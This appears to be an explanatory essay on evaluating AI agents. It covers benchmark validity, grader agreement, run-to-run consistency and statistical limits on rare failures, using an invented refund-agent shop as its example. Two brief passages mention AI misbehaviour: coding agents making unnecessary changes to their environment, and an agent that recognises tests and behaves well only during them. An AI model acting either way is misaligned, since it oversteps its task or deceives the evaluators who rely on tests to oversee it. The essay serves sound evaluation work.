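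General ability is another complication, because any models that are better at nearly everything will lead both the reasoning and the knowledge rankings, even if reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities. Desai and colleagues did not remove this effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that model size predicted performance on a public leaderboard so well that standard methods for extracting separate abilities largely recovered size. Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size separately, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately.

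So BBQ-accuracy may rise with general ability rather than reasoning in particular. The bias benchmarks also agree poorly with one another, which makes them a weak standard of comparison. Even so, BBQ-accuracy is still inadequate as the only evidence about bias, because a score that rises with general ability would mislead in much the same way.

Desai and colleagues found that eight of their nine main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released later, so the findings do not depend on a few old models. All nine also held when they replaced their default automated grader with another model. They have published their data, so the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the rankings fairly cheaply.

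Rankings can only raise suspicions about what a benchmark measures, and checking those suspicions requires reading the questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishers should release every question and response because a total score can hide faulty questions and unintended shortcuts. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items.

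### When two graders agree by luck

A good definition is of little use if the people who apply it disagree. Suppose the invented shop's two graders each read the same 1,000 transcripts, with these results:

| | Second grader flags it | Second grader does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader flags it** | 10 | 25 |
| **First grader does not** | 25 | 940 |

The graders agreed on 950 transcripts, or 95%, but most of these were ordinary conversations that almost anyone would pass. Each grader flagged 35 transcripts, or 3.5%. If they had flagged that many at random, they would both have flagged about 0.1% of the transcripts (0.035 × 0.035) and both passed about 93.1% (0.965 × 0.965), for a total agreement of about 93.2%.

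Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders improve on luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.95 − 0.93245) ÷ (1 − 0.93245), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The raw counts also show low agreement, since at least one grader flagged 60 transcripts but both flagged only 10 of those. The shop should find out why the graders disagree before it reports any number. Perhaps one grader flags every offer to explain something slowly to a retired customer, while the other flags the offer only if the customer already seemed to understand. The shop can then clarify this point in the rating guide and have both graders rate new transcripts.

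Kappa can be much higher even when raw agreement is lower. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of a model's answers to legal questions, less than the shop's 95%. Because correct and incorrect answers were both common, chance alone would have produced only about 55% agreement, and kappa is about 0.74.

In the same data, the automated grader was stricter than people, which kappa does not show. It rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of all cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9%. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports several statistics together to catch such differences. If a grader gives every essay five points less than a human examiner does, it will rank the essays in the same order and its marks will correlate perfectly with the examiner's, but it may fail students who should pass.

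Cohen's kappa suits only one arrangement of graders. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, matches other common arrangements to suitable statistics:

| Graders | Type of rating | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| The same two for every case | Yes or no, or unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| The same two for every case | Ordered, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more |
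| Three or more, with the same number for every case | Yes or no, or unordered categories | Fleiss' kappa |
| Three or more, with the same number for every case | Ordered | Krippendorff's alpha |
| A number that varies between cases | Any | Krippendorff's alpha |

Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when the score will decide whether a system goes into use. These are one researcher's proposals, and the older labels that many AI papers use, such as "substantial" for anything above 0.61, come from behavioural research with human raters and have no special authority either. The shop's 0.26 is too low by any of these standards.

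### When the grader is a language model

Reading 1,000 transcripts is slow, so evaluators increasingly give the rating guide to a language model. They then have to show that the model grades as a competent person would, and many evaluators don't. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The sample was chosen to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion for the whole field may well be lower.

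*Reliability without Validity* (2026) shows how much correcting for chance agreement can lower a grader's score. It tested 21 language models as graders on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Even the best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the reference labels 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.511. The average gaps on the study's other two benchmarks were 23.7 and 10.2 points, so readers cannot estimate kappa by subtracting a fixed amount from a published agreement rate.

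A grader's kappa is easier to judge when compared with the kappa between two people doing the same work. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its automated grader and human annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators, so the grader agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with one another. Caban cites a less encouraging comparison, in which two people reached 0.835 with each other. A single language model reached 0.567, a panel of three did worse at 0.432, and a text-matching program reached 0.049.

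Results vary as much within a subject as between subjects. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between automated graders and experts across ten studies, enough to meet Caban's minimum for safety scoring. But *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns replies to users who show signs of psychosis, found overall kappas of 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for three graders. On individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion, kappas ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. An evaluator who published only the overall kappa would hide the criteria on which a grader is unreliable.

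*Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping in language models, shows a practical way to check a bias grader. Two researchers used the automated grader's categories to label 150 responses, with 50 from each of three tasks and a balance of bias types and models. They then compared the grader's labels with each person's, and the two people's labels with each other. The invented shop could do the same with transcripts from different kinds of complaint.

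A random sample may contain no cases of a rare behaviour to check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to flag runs in which coding agents made unnecessary changes to their computer environment. On code-writing tasks, it flagged 10% of runs for one combination of agent and model, but only 0.17% for another. A random sample of 100 runs from the second would most likely include no flagged runs. An evaluator can add flagged runs and suspicious-looking unflagged ones to the sample, but must then report that the sample does not reflect how often the behaviour occurs.

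High agreement among automated graders can also be misleading. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared three language models with three human examiners on 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The models agreed with one another more than the examiners did, with an average weighted kappa of 0.71 against 0.47. Most of the difference came from three answers on a point that the marking rules did not cover. Without those three, the two groups were about equally consistent. The examiners' disagreement revealed the gap in the rules, and a study using only the models would have missed it.

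Caban points out that graders can agree perfectly about a distorted input. Two copies of one model may share blind spots when grading, just as they may when checking refunds, and their kappa would still be high.

### Why a valid score does not predict what happens in use

Even if the shop has a sound definition and reliable graders, and the developer of the rented model has an equally sound bias benchmark, the shop cannot conclude from the benchmark that the refund agent will treat customers well. Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* why two well-supported claims do not always support a third.

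Reynolds gives a hypothetical example from legal research. A model answers 90% of test questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Both figures are encouraging, but neither study measured how often the tool fails to find a crucial case. If this happens in 20% of requests, a fifth of the final memos will be defective, and the lawyers will not notice because nothing in the drafts looks wrong.

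Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation that found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds argues that one study's result can be used in another only if the two match in five respects: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The developer's benchmark and the shop's question differ in all five. The developer tested a bare model on written test questions some months ago. The shop wants to know how an agent with a refund policy and an order database will treat its own customers next month.

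Even a perfect match may not be enough. Imagine two refund agents that each handle 1,000 claims. Agent A makes 10 wrong decisions and agent B makes 30. Staff review every decision and catch 30 of the 40 errors, or 75%. A manager who applies that rate to each agent would expect 2.5 errors to remain from A and 7.5 from B. But if A's errors are subtle and B's are obvious, staff might catch only 2 of A's and 28 of B's. Then 8 errors remain from A and 2 from B, and the agent with the better test score does more harm. The manager's calculation works only if staff catch the same share of each agent's errors.

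Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires designed for humans about sexism, racism and morality. The models' scores were related to one another as psychological theory predicts, which is evidence of convergent validity. But the scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women. For sexism and racism, worse scores sometimes went along with less biased behaviour.

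The most direct fix is to test the system people will use on the kinds of cases it will handle. In Reynolds's main example, also hypothetical, a law firm tries a research assistant on 200 requests of each of two kinds and has lawyers review every draft. Defects remain in 1 memo of the first kind and 18 of the second. The firm has good reason to use the assistant only for the first kind of request, and it must repeat the test when the model or the database changes.

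After such a test, the firm no longer needs the benchmark for this decision, though the test does not show that the benchmark was right. The firm might still use a benchmark to choose which products to try. The invented shop could likewise use published bias scores to shortlist models, then grade transcripts of each model handling complaints from the shop's customers.

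## Testing whether a system behaves the same way each time

When the invented shop grades a transcript, it learns how the refund agent handled that complaint on one occasion. If the customer sent the same complaint again, the agent might decide differently. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, and even with that randomness turned off, small differences in how a busy server does its arithmetic can change an answer.

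*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 attempts by AI agents at a standard set of programming tasks. An agent's score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. A developer who reports an improvement of two or three points from one run may therefore be reporting random variation.

### Four qualities from safety engineering

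Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed how several industries judge machines that must not fail, and found four qualities that recur:

- Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Aviation standards require this of software that controls a flight.
- Robustness means coping when conditions change. Aircraft sensors have to work in extreme heat and cold, and a car-industry standard covers sensor limitations that cause failures even when every part works as designed.
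- Predictability means that people can tell when the system is likely to fail. Nuclear analysts model thousands of possible failures in advance.
- Bounded severity, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety, means that failures do limited harm. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

Rabanser and colleagues' profile of an AI agent has twelve measures, grouped under these four qualities. They offer it as a first step. It does not establish operational reliability in the engineer's full sense, which requires an agreed definition of failure, a known operating profile and a limited range of conditions. They argue that AI agents have none of these yet.

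### The test, step by step

They used two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers, and the researchers kept only 26 of the 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve things like browsing the web and reading files. The procedure was:

1. Run every task five times without changing anything, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allows it. Compare the results, the actions taken, and the time and cost.
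2. Reword the instructions. A language model wrote five versions of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users produce.
3. Make tools fail. The test software selected one tool call in five for a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
4. Alter the interfaces but keep their meaning. A database field called "flight_number" might become "flightNumber", and 14:00 might become 2:00 PM.
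5. Ask the agent, after each task, how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
6. Have a language model read the record of each task, look for broken rules and rate how serious they are.

For steps 2 to 4, the score is the agent's accuracy under the change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

The invented shop could follow the same steps with its own complaints, but a person should read the reworded ones, because the filter that Rabanser and colleagues describe removed only formatting errors and very short versions. If a rewording leaves out the date of purchase, the agent has a different task, and a wrong decision is not evidence that the agent is sensitive to wording.

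### Calculating consistency

For each task, the measure of consistent results is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the task's success rate. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The researchers then average the scores over all tasks.

Suppose the refund agent decides a certain complaint correctly 90% of the time, so p is 0.9. The score is then (2p − 1)² = 0.8² = 0.64. The chance of five correct decisions in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

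If the agent decides a complaint correctly only 10% of the time, that complaint also scores 0.64, because the formula gives high scores for consistent failure. On the Princeton team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, while one with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.71. The shop should therefore also report the chance that every one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers write as pass^k. Pass@k, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, suits a programmer who can try several times and keep the best result, but a customer usually gets one decision.

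A second problem is that nobody knows p, and five runs give only a rough estimate. Imagine a task on which the agent's success is a coin flip, so the true score is 0. Five runs cannot split evenly, so the observed score is always higher:

| Successes in five runs | Observed score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 2 in 32 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 | 10 in 32 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 | 20 in 32 |

The average observed score is 0.2. In general, with five runs, the expected score is 4p(1 − p)/5 higher than the true score, where p is the success rate. For the complaint with a 90% success rate, the difference is 0.072, so the shop should expect a score of about 0.71 when the true score is 0.64.

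Rabanser and colleagues do not correct for this. They explain that the score is meant to describe the runs that took place, not to estimate how the agent would behave in others. They adopted this formula after readers found that an earlier one mistakenly gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs did not all have the same result. Consistency scores from the first version of the paper are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

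A buyer wants to know about future runs, and can correct the published score for this by multiplying it by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. The correction also works on an average over many tasks, as long as the runs are independent. A published 0.83 becomes 0.79, and the coin flip's average of 0.2 becomes 0.

### What the 15 models did

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The 15 models were released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability showed small gains over 24 months of model progress, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and barely visible improvement on GAIA.

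That comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, because the two scales have different starting points. An agent that reported 50% confidence after every task would score 0.75 for predictability no matter how badly it performed. So weak models can start with fairly high reliability scores, which leaves less room for improvement.

The separate measures are more informative. This table compares two OpenAI models released about four months apart, using figures from Princeton's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

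| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Altered interfaces | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |

An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a task the agent got right had a higher confidence rating than one it got wrong, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A shop that wants to send doubtful complaints to staff needs an agent with good discrimination. An agent that reports 80% confidence for every complaint may be perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its ratings to choose which complaints to check.

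GPT-5.5 is much more accurate and better at judging its own work, but hardly more consistent. The comparison used only 26 tasks, so a change in one task could account for the whole difference in outcome consistency. On GAIA, Princeton researchers found GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

Rewording separated the models more than most other changes did. Scores averaged over the two benchmarks range from 0.76 to 0.96, while most models scored close to 1 on tool faults. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a server error seems a bigger obstacle than casual phrasing. This may be partly because the faults were mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. If the experiment ran that way, only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 ×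 0.5 × 0.3) returned an error to the agent.

A model's robustness can also change from one product to another. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) changed programming tasks without changing their meaning. With one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), a Qwen model lost 0.2 percentage points and was the most robust model tested. With another scaffold, it lost 5.2 points on the same benchmark and was the most fragile. This is another reason for the shop to test the refund agent as built.

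### Results from newer models

The newest model in the Princeton study dates from May 2026. Later benchmarks have run newer models repeatedly but have not measured the full profile. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests how dependably models answer questions, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests them on business workflows, and *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests them on financial audit tasks.

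| Benchmark | Model | Success in one attempt | Success in every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 93.4% | 91.5% (4 attempts) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% (20 attempts) |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 attempts) |
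| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% (8 attempts) |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% (8 attempts) |

The last column can't be calculated from the one before it. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of success on every workflow, it would succeed in all 20 attempts at a workflow only about 0.03% of the time. In fact, it succeeded every time on 241 workflows, failed every time on 106, and had mixed results on about 160. Its failures are concentrated in certain workflows, which helps a company that can identify them.

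The same concentration explains why some researchers see little variation between runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated a whole benchmark three times with two models, and their scores typically moved by only about one point, too little to change which model ranked higher. But a steady total can hide a lot of variation in individual cases. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and its overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 in some runs but not others. The invented shop could use such a list to send staff the kinds of complaint that its system handles inconsistently.

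### Is reliability worth measuring separately?

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that more accurate models tend to be more consistent when they repeat a task, and Claude Fable 5.2 lost only two points over four attempts at its exam. These results give some support to the view that reliability will follow as models improve, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks.

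For now, accuracy alone is not enough for a company choosing between AI systems. On the business workflows, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-6 Astra completed nearly twice as many workflows on all 20 attempts.

Another objection is that varied paths can be harmless. The profile lowers an agent's consistency score if it takes different actions across runs, or the same actions in a different order, even when they all succeed. It rarely matters whether the refund agent reads the policy before or after it looks up the order. Rabanser and colleagues agree that users can leave the path measures out, for instance when they want an agent to explore several solutions.

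Identical paths are also weak evidence that an agent is right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that consistent behaviour was associated with correct answers overall, but on hard questions the answer was wrong in 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found agents that called the same tools in the same order but entered different values. The refund agent could likewise follow the same steps twice but pay £20 the first time and £40 the second. The shop would do better to check only the few parts of the path that matter, such as whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before paying.

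Rabanser and colleagues concede that their choice of measures and weights is subjective. Outcome consistency is a third of the consistency score, which is a third of the total, so it counts for only one-ninth. The agent's ratings of its own confidence make up the whole predictability score and count for one-third. A business that cares mainly about giving customers the same answer would be unlikely to choose those weights. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses many of the same measures but keeps them separate, and has testers set a minimum for each before the runs begin. That seems better for anyone deciding whether to use a particular agent.

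### Why severity stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averaging it with the other scores could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate constraint, so a gain in robustness cannot offset a decline in safety. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1.

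Even the separate safety score can sound too reassuring. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, which gives a safety score of 0.96. A manager who saw only that score might not realize that about one task in 16 involved a violation. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models.

The severity weights have the same weakness as the rankings in an FMEA. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation. The thresholds are also lenient. The automated grader's instructions describe a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula assigns those ratings the medium weight of 0.5.

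The shop would do better to count serious violations directly and write down its limits before testing. It might require the agent to decide at least 95% of test complaints correctly in all five runs and never to pay the wrong person. The second limit is harder to verify because a short test can easily miss a rare mistake.

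## What a test without failures shows about rare failures

The invented shop wants the refund agent never to pay the wrong person. Suppose testers submit 3,000 realistic complaints and the agent pays the right person every time. The agent may never make this mistake, or it may make it too rarely for it to have occurred in the test. Testers can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate from this result, but only under assumptions that AI agents often break.

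### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent pays the wrong person on any one request. If the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small medical trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the approximation that uses 3 to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

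For 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a shop with 100,000 requests a month would pay the wrong person 100 times a month. To lower the limit to 1 in a million, the testers would need about 3 million clean tests. A single failure would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 4.7 million tests.

The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such effects look more common than they are.

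A clean record is also weaker evidence if people didn't look hard for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thorough the search for harms was. If the shop's automated grader detects only 80% of wrong payments, 3,000 clean tests count as 2,400, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1 in 800.

### The odds for the next 3,000 requests

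A manager may care less about a ceiling than about what will happen next. Bayesian inference can answer that. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the tests, and updates it with the results. Under a uniform prior, every failure rate from 0 to 100% starts out equally plausible. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m requests will also go right is:

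(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the refund agent has a 3,001 in 6,001 chance, or about 50%, of handling 3,000 more requests correctly. Its chance of handling all 100,000 requests in a month correctly is about 3%.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that if an observer begins with no useful knowledge and sees continuously running software go 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half. To give even odds to a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000, the observer must have believed in roughly that result before the test began.

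### Limits that aircraft software ran into

Aviation regulators ask for failure rates far lower than any shop would need. Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test flight software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such software runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so testers would have to wait a long time to see even one:

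| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, added that budgets rarely allowed more than 10 copies of such expensive systems.

Littlewood and Strigini asked whether other evidence, such as a developer's record, could fill the gap. If all of a developer's previous products met their target, and an assessor starts with a uniform prior about the developer's methods, the same kind of formula gives the chance that the next product will meet its target too. After five successes out of five, that chance is 6 in 7, which is much too low for an aircraft. Combining this record with a long test without failures can increase the assessor's confidence, but not dramatically.

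According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

People later cited the 1993 argument as proof that nobody can verify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no such limit, because it depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Computers had also become fast enough to simulate very long tests. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the pass/fail check works.

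The refund agent is in that position. Its developer can run thousands of copies at once, and 3 million simulated conversations may be affordable. Writing 3 million realistic complaints that differ in ways that matter is much harder, and so is checking the results. If the automated grader raises a false alarm on 1 transcript in 1,000, somebody will have to read 3,000 transcripts in which nothing went wrong.

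### When the tests resemble one another

Testers often enlarge a small set of scenarios by rewording them. Suppose the shop's 3,000 tests are 300 complaints, each worded 10 ways. An agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too, so those nine tests add less information than nine new complaints would.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which similarity within groups inflates the variance of an average:

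design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups

If the correlation between paraphrases is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 3,000 tests then count as about 545 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180.

Adding more paraphrases hardly helps. With 100 versions of each complaint, the shop would run 30,000 tests, but the design effect would be 50.5, so they would count as only about 594 independent tests. Writing new complaints would help much more. Repeating identical complaints, as testers do to measure consistency, has the same weakness as paraphrasing them.

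For a clean test, 545 is a cautious figure, because the same correlation can arise from different patterns of failure. Under the beta-binomial model, a common way to describe grouped failures, the shop's tests would count as about 880. A larger problem is that the shop cannot estimate the correlation when every test has passed, because the results don't vary. It could use the correlation for a less serious error that does occur, such as a miscalculated amount, or report the limit for several plausible values.

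### When customers or the model change

The rule of three also assumes that the test complaints match the operating profile. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software has no single reliability, because the same program can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another.

Suppose 2,700 of the shop's tests concerned late parcels and 300 concerned damaged goods, matching its usual nine-to-one mix of complaints. A new courier then breaks so many items that damaged goods make up half of all complaints. The limit on the overall failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, because any failures the tests missed could all involve damaged goods. The separate limits stay at 1 in 900 for late parcels and 1 in 100 for damaged goods. If the shop does not know its mix at all, it can safely claim only the 1 in 100 limit, and the tests provide no limit for any type of complaint they did not include.

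Adding up the separate limits, weighted by how common each complaint is in the original mix, gives 2 in 1,000. This is twice the limit that the same tests support when taken together. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism.

A new model version is a bigger problem because the shop tested the old one. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs results from the exact configuration in use, and that a change to the model, the prompt or a tool requires new tests of anything it may affect. Some of the old evidence can still count. If the payment software enforces a £100 cap that the model cannot override, the tests of that cap still apply. The shop can also reuse its complaints if the developer has not trained the new model on them. The old record can support a prior belief about the new version if the shop has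 good reason to think it is no worse.

Developers often change a system because a test has failed, and they may then want to restart the test count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. Under a uniform prior, reaching a 99% chance that the next 46 requests will all go right takes 4,602 tests if none fail and 9,229 if one does.

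Even this assumption can be too generous. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to the damage it might do. A developer who retrains a language model to stop one kind of wrong payment could easily cause another kind.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The uniform prior is convenient but hard to defend. It makes a 90% failure rate as plausible as a 1% rate, which is absurd for a product about to launch. A realistic prior would need a probability for every range of failure rates, and few assessors could justify that much detail.

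Conservative Bayesian inference requires an assessor to state only the few beliefs that the evidence supports. It then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them would give.

Suppose the shop's assessor is 50% confident, from the agent's design and earlier trials, that it pays the wrong person at most once in 10,000 requests. The assessor has no view about how the other 50% is spread. The shop needs a rate below 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, half the belief sits at exactly 1 in 10,000. The other half sits at 1 in 1,000, because an agent that only just misses the target is the hardest bad agent to detect. After n clean tests:

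confidence = (0.5 × 0.9999ⁿ) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.999ⁿ)

After 3,000 clean tests, this comes to 94%.

The calculation still assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, also let the assessor doubt this assumption. In their model, the result of each test can depend on the result before it. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first result, so an agent that fails 1 request in 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of a clean record, however many tests are run.

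Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, which means that successes tend to follow successes. In the worst case, that 5% goes to the extreme just described. The second term below the line becomes 0.45 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.999, and the shop's confidence changes as follows:

| Clean tests | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
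|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 68% |
| 3,000 | 94% | 84% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 33% |

With the doubt included, confidence peaks at about 85% and then falls, even though the agent passes every test. Even an agent that fails only once in 10,000 requests has just a 5% chance of passing 30,000 independent tests. After that many successes, a flaw in the test becomes more plausible. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test cases may be too easy or that the pass/fail check may miss failures. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well during them would produce the same results.

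A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken what passing them shows. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao consider software that has passed 100,000 tests and that the assessor believes cannot be perfect. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 21,000. With a doubt of only 0.35%, they can be 99% confident only that it is below 1 in 10.

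The effect is much smaller if the software might contain no faults at all, because faultless software would also run indefinitely without failing. Faultless software is a reasonable hope for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant. Salako and Zhao rule it out for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and it is just as unrealistic for an agent built on a language model.

A few failures can help by ruling out the extreme case, in which the test cannot reveal failures at all. Confidence can then approach certainty as successes accumulate, although this can take many more tests. If the assessor's initial confidence in the system was too weak, no number of successes will be enough.

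Salako and Muhammad accept that worst-case priors, such as one in which a system's first result repeats forever, do not describe what an assessor believes. They describe the most pessimistic possibility that the assessor's evidence has not yet excluded. The 33% in the table is therefore a poor forecast of how the refund agent will behave, but it is a good reason to check the test before running more of it. The shop could give its grader transcripts that contain known wrong payments, or run an older, weaker model on the same complaints to see whether they expose its mistakes.

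Caution greatly increases the number of tests needed, even when the tests are independent. In Salako and Muhammad's comparison, an assessor with a uniform prior needed 4,602 clean tests to support a claim about the next 46 requests. An assessor who committed to only a few features of that prior needed between 39,294 and 46,861 for the same claim, depending on which features were fixed. Solid evidence for a stronger prior would lower the number, so working to justify beliefs may avoid a lot of testing.

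### Counting failures in real use

Once a system is in service, its users supply far more cases than any test team could. To compare periods or products, an evaluator needs to know both the number of failures and the exposure, meaning how much the system was used. Ten wrong payments in 1,000 requests is a much higher failure rate than twenty in 100,000. Pan and colleagues warn that failure rates cannot be calculated from collections of AI incident reports, because nobody recorded how much the systems were used.

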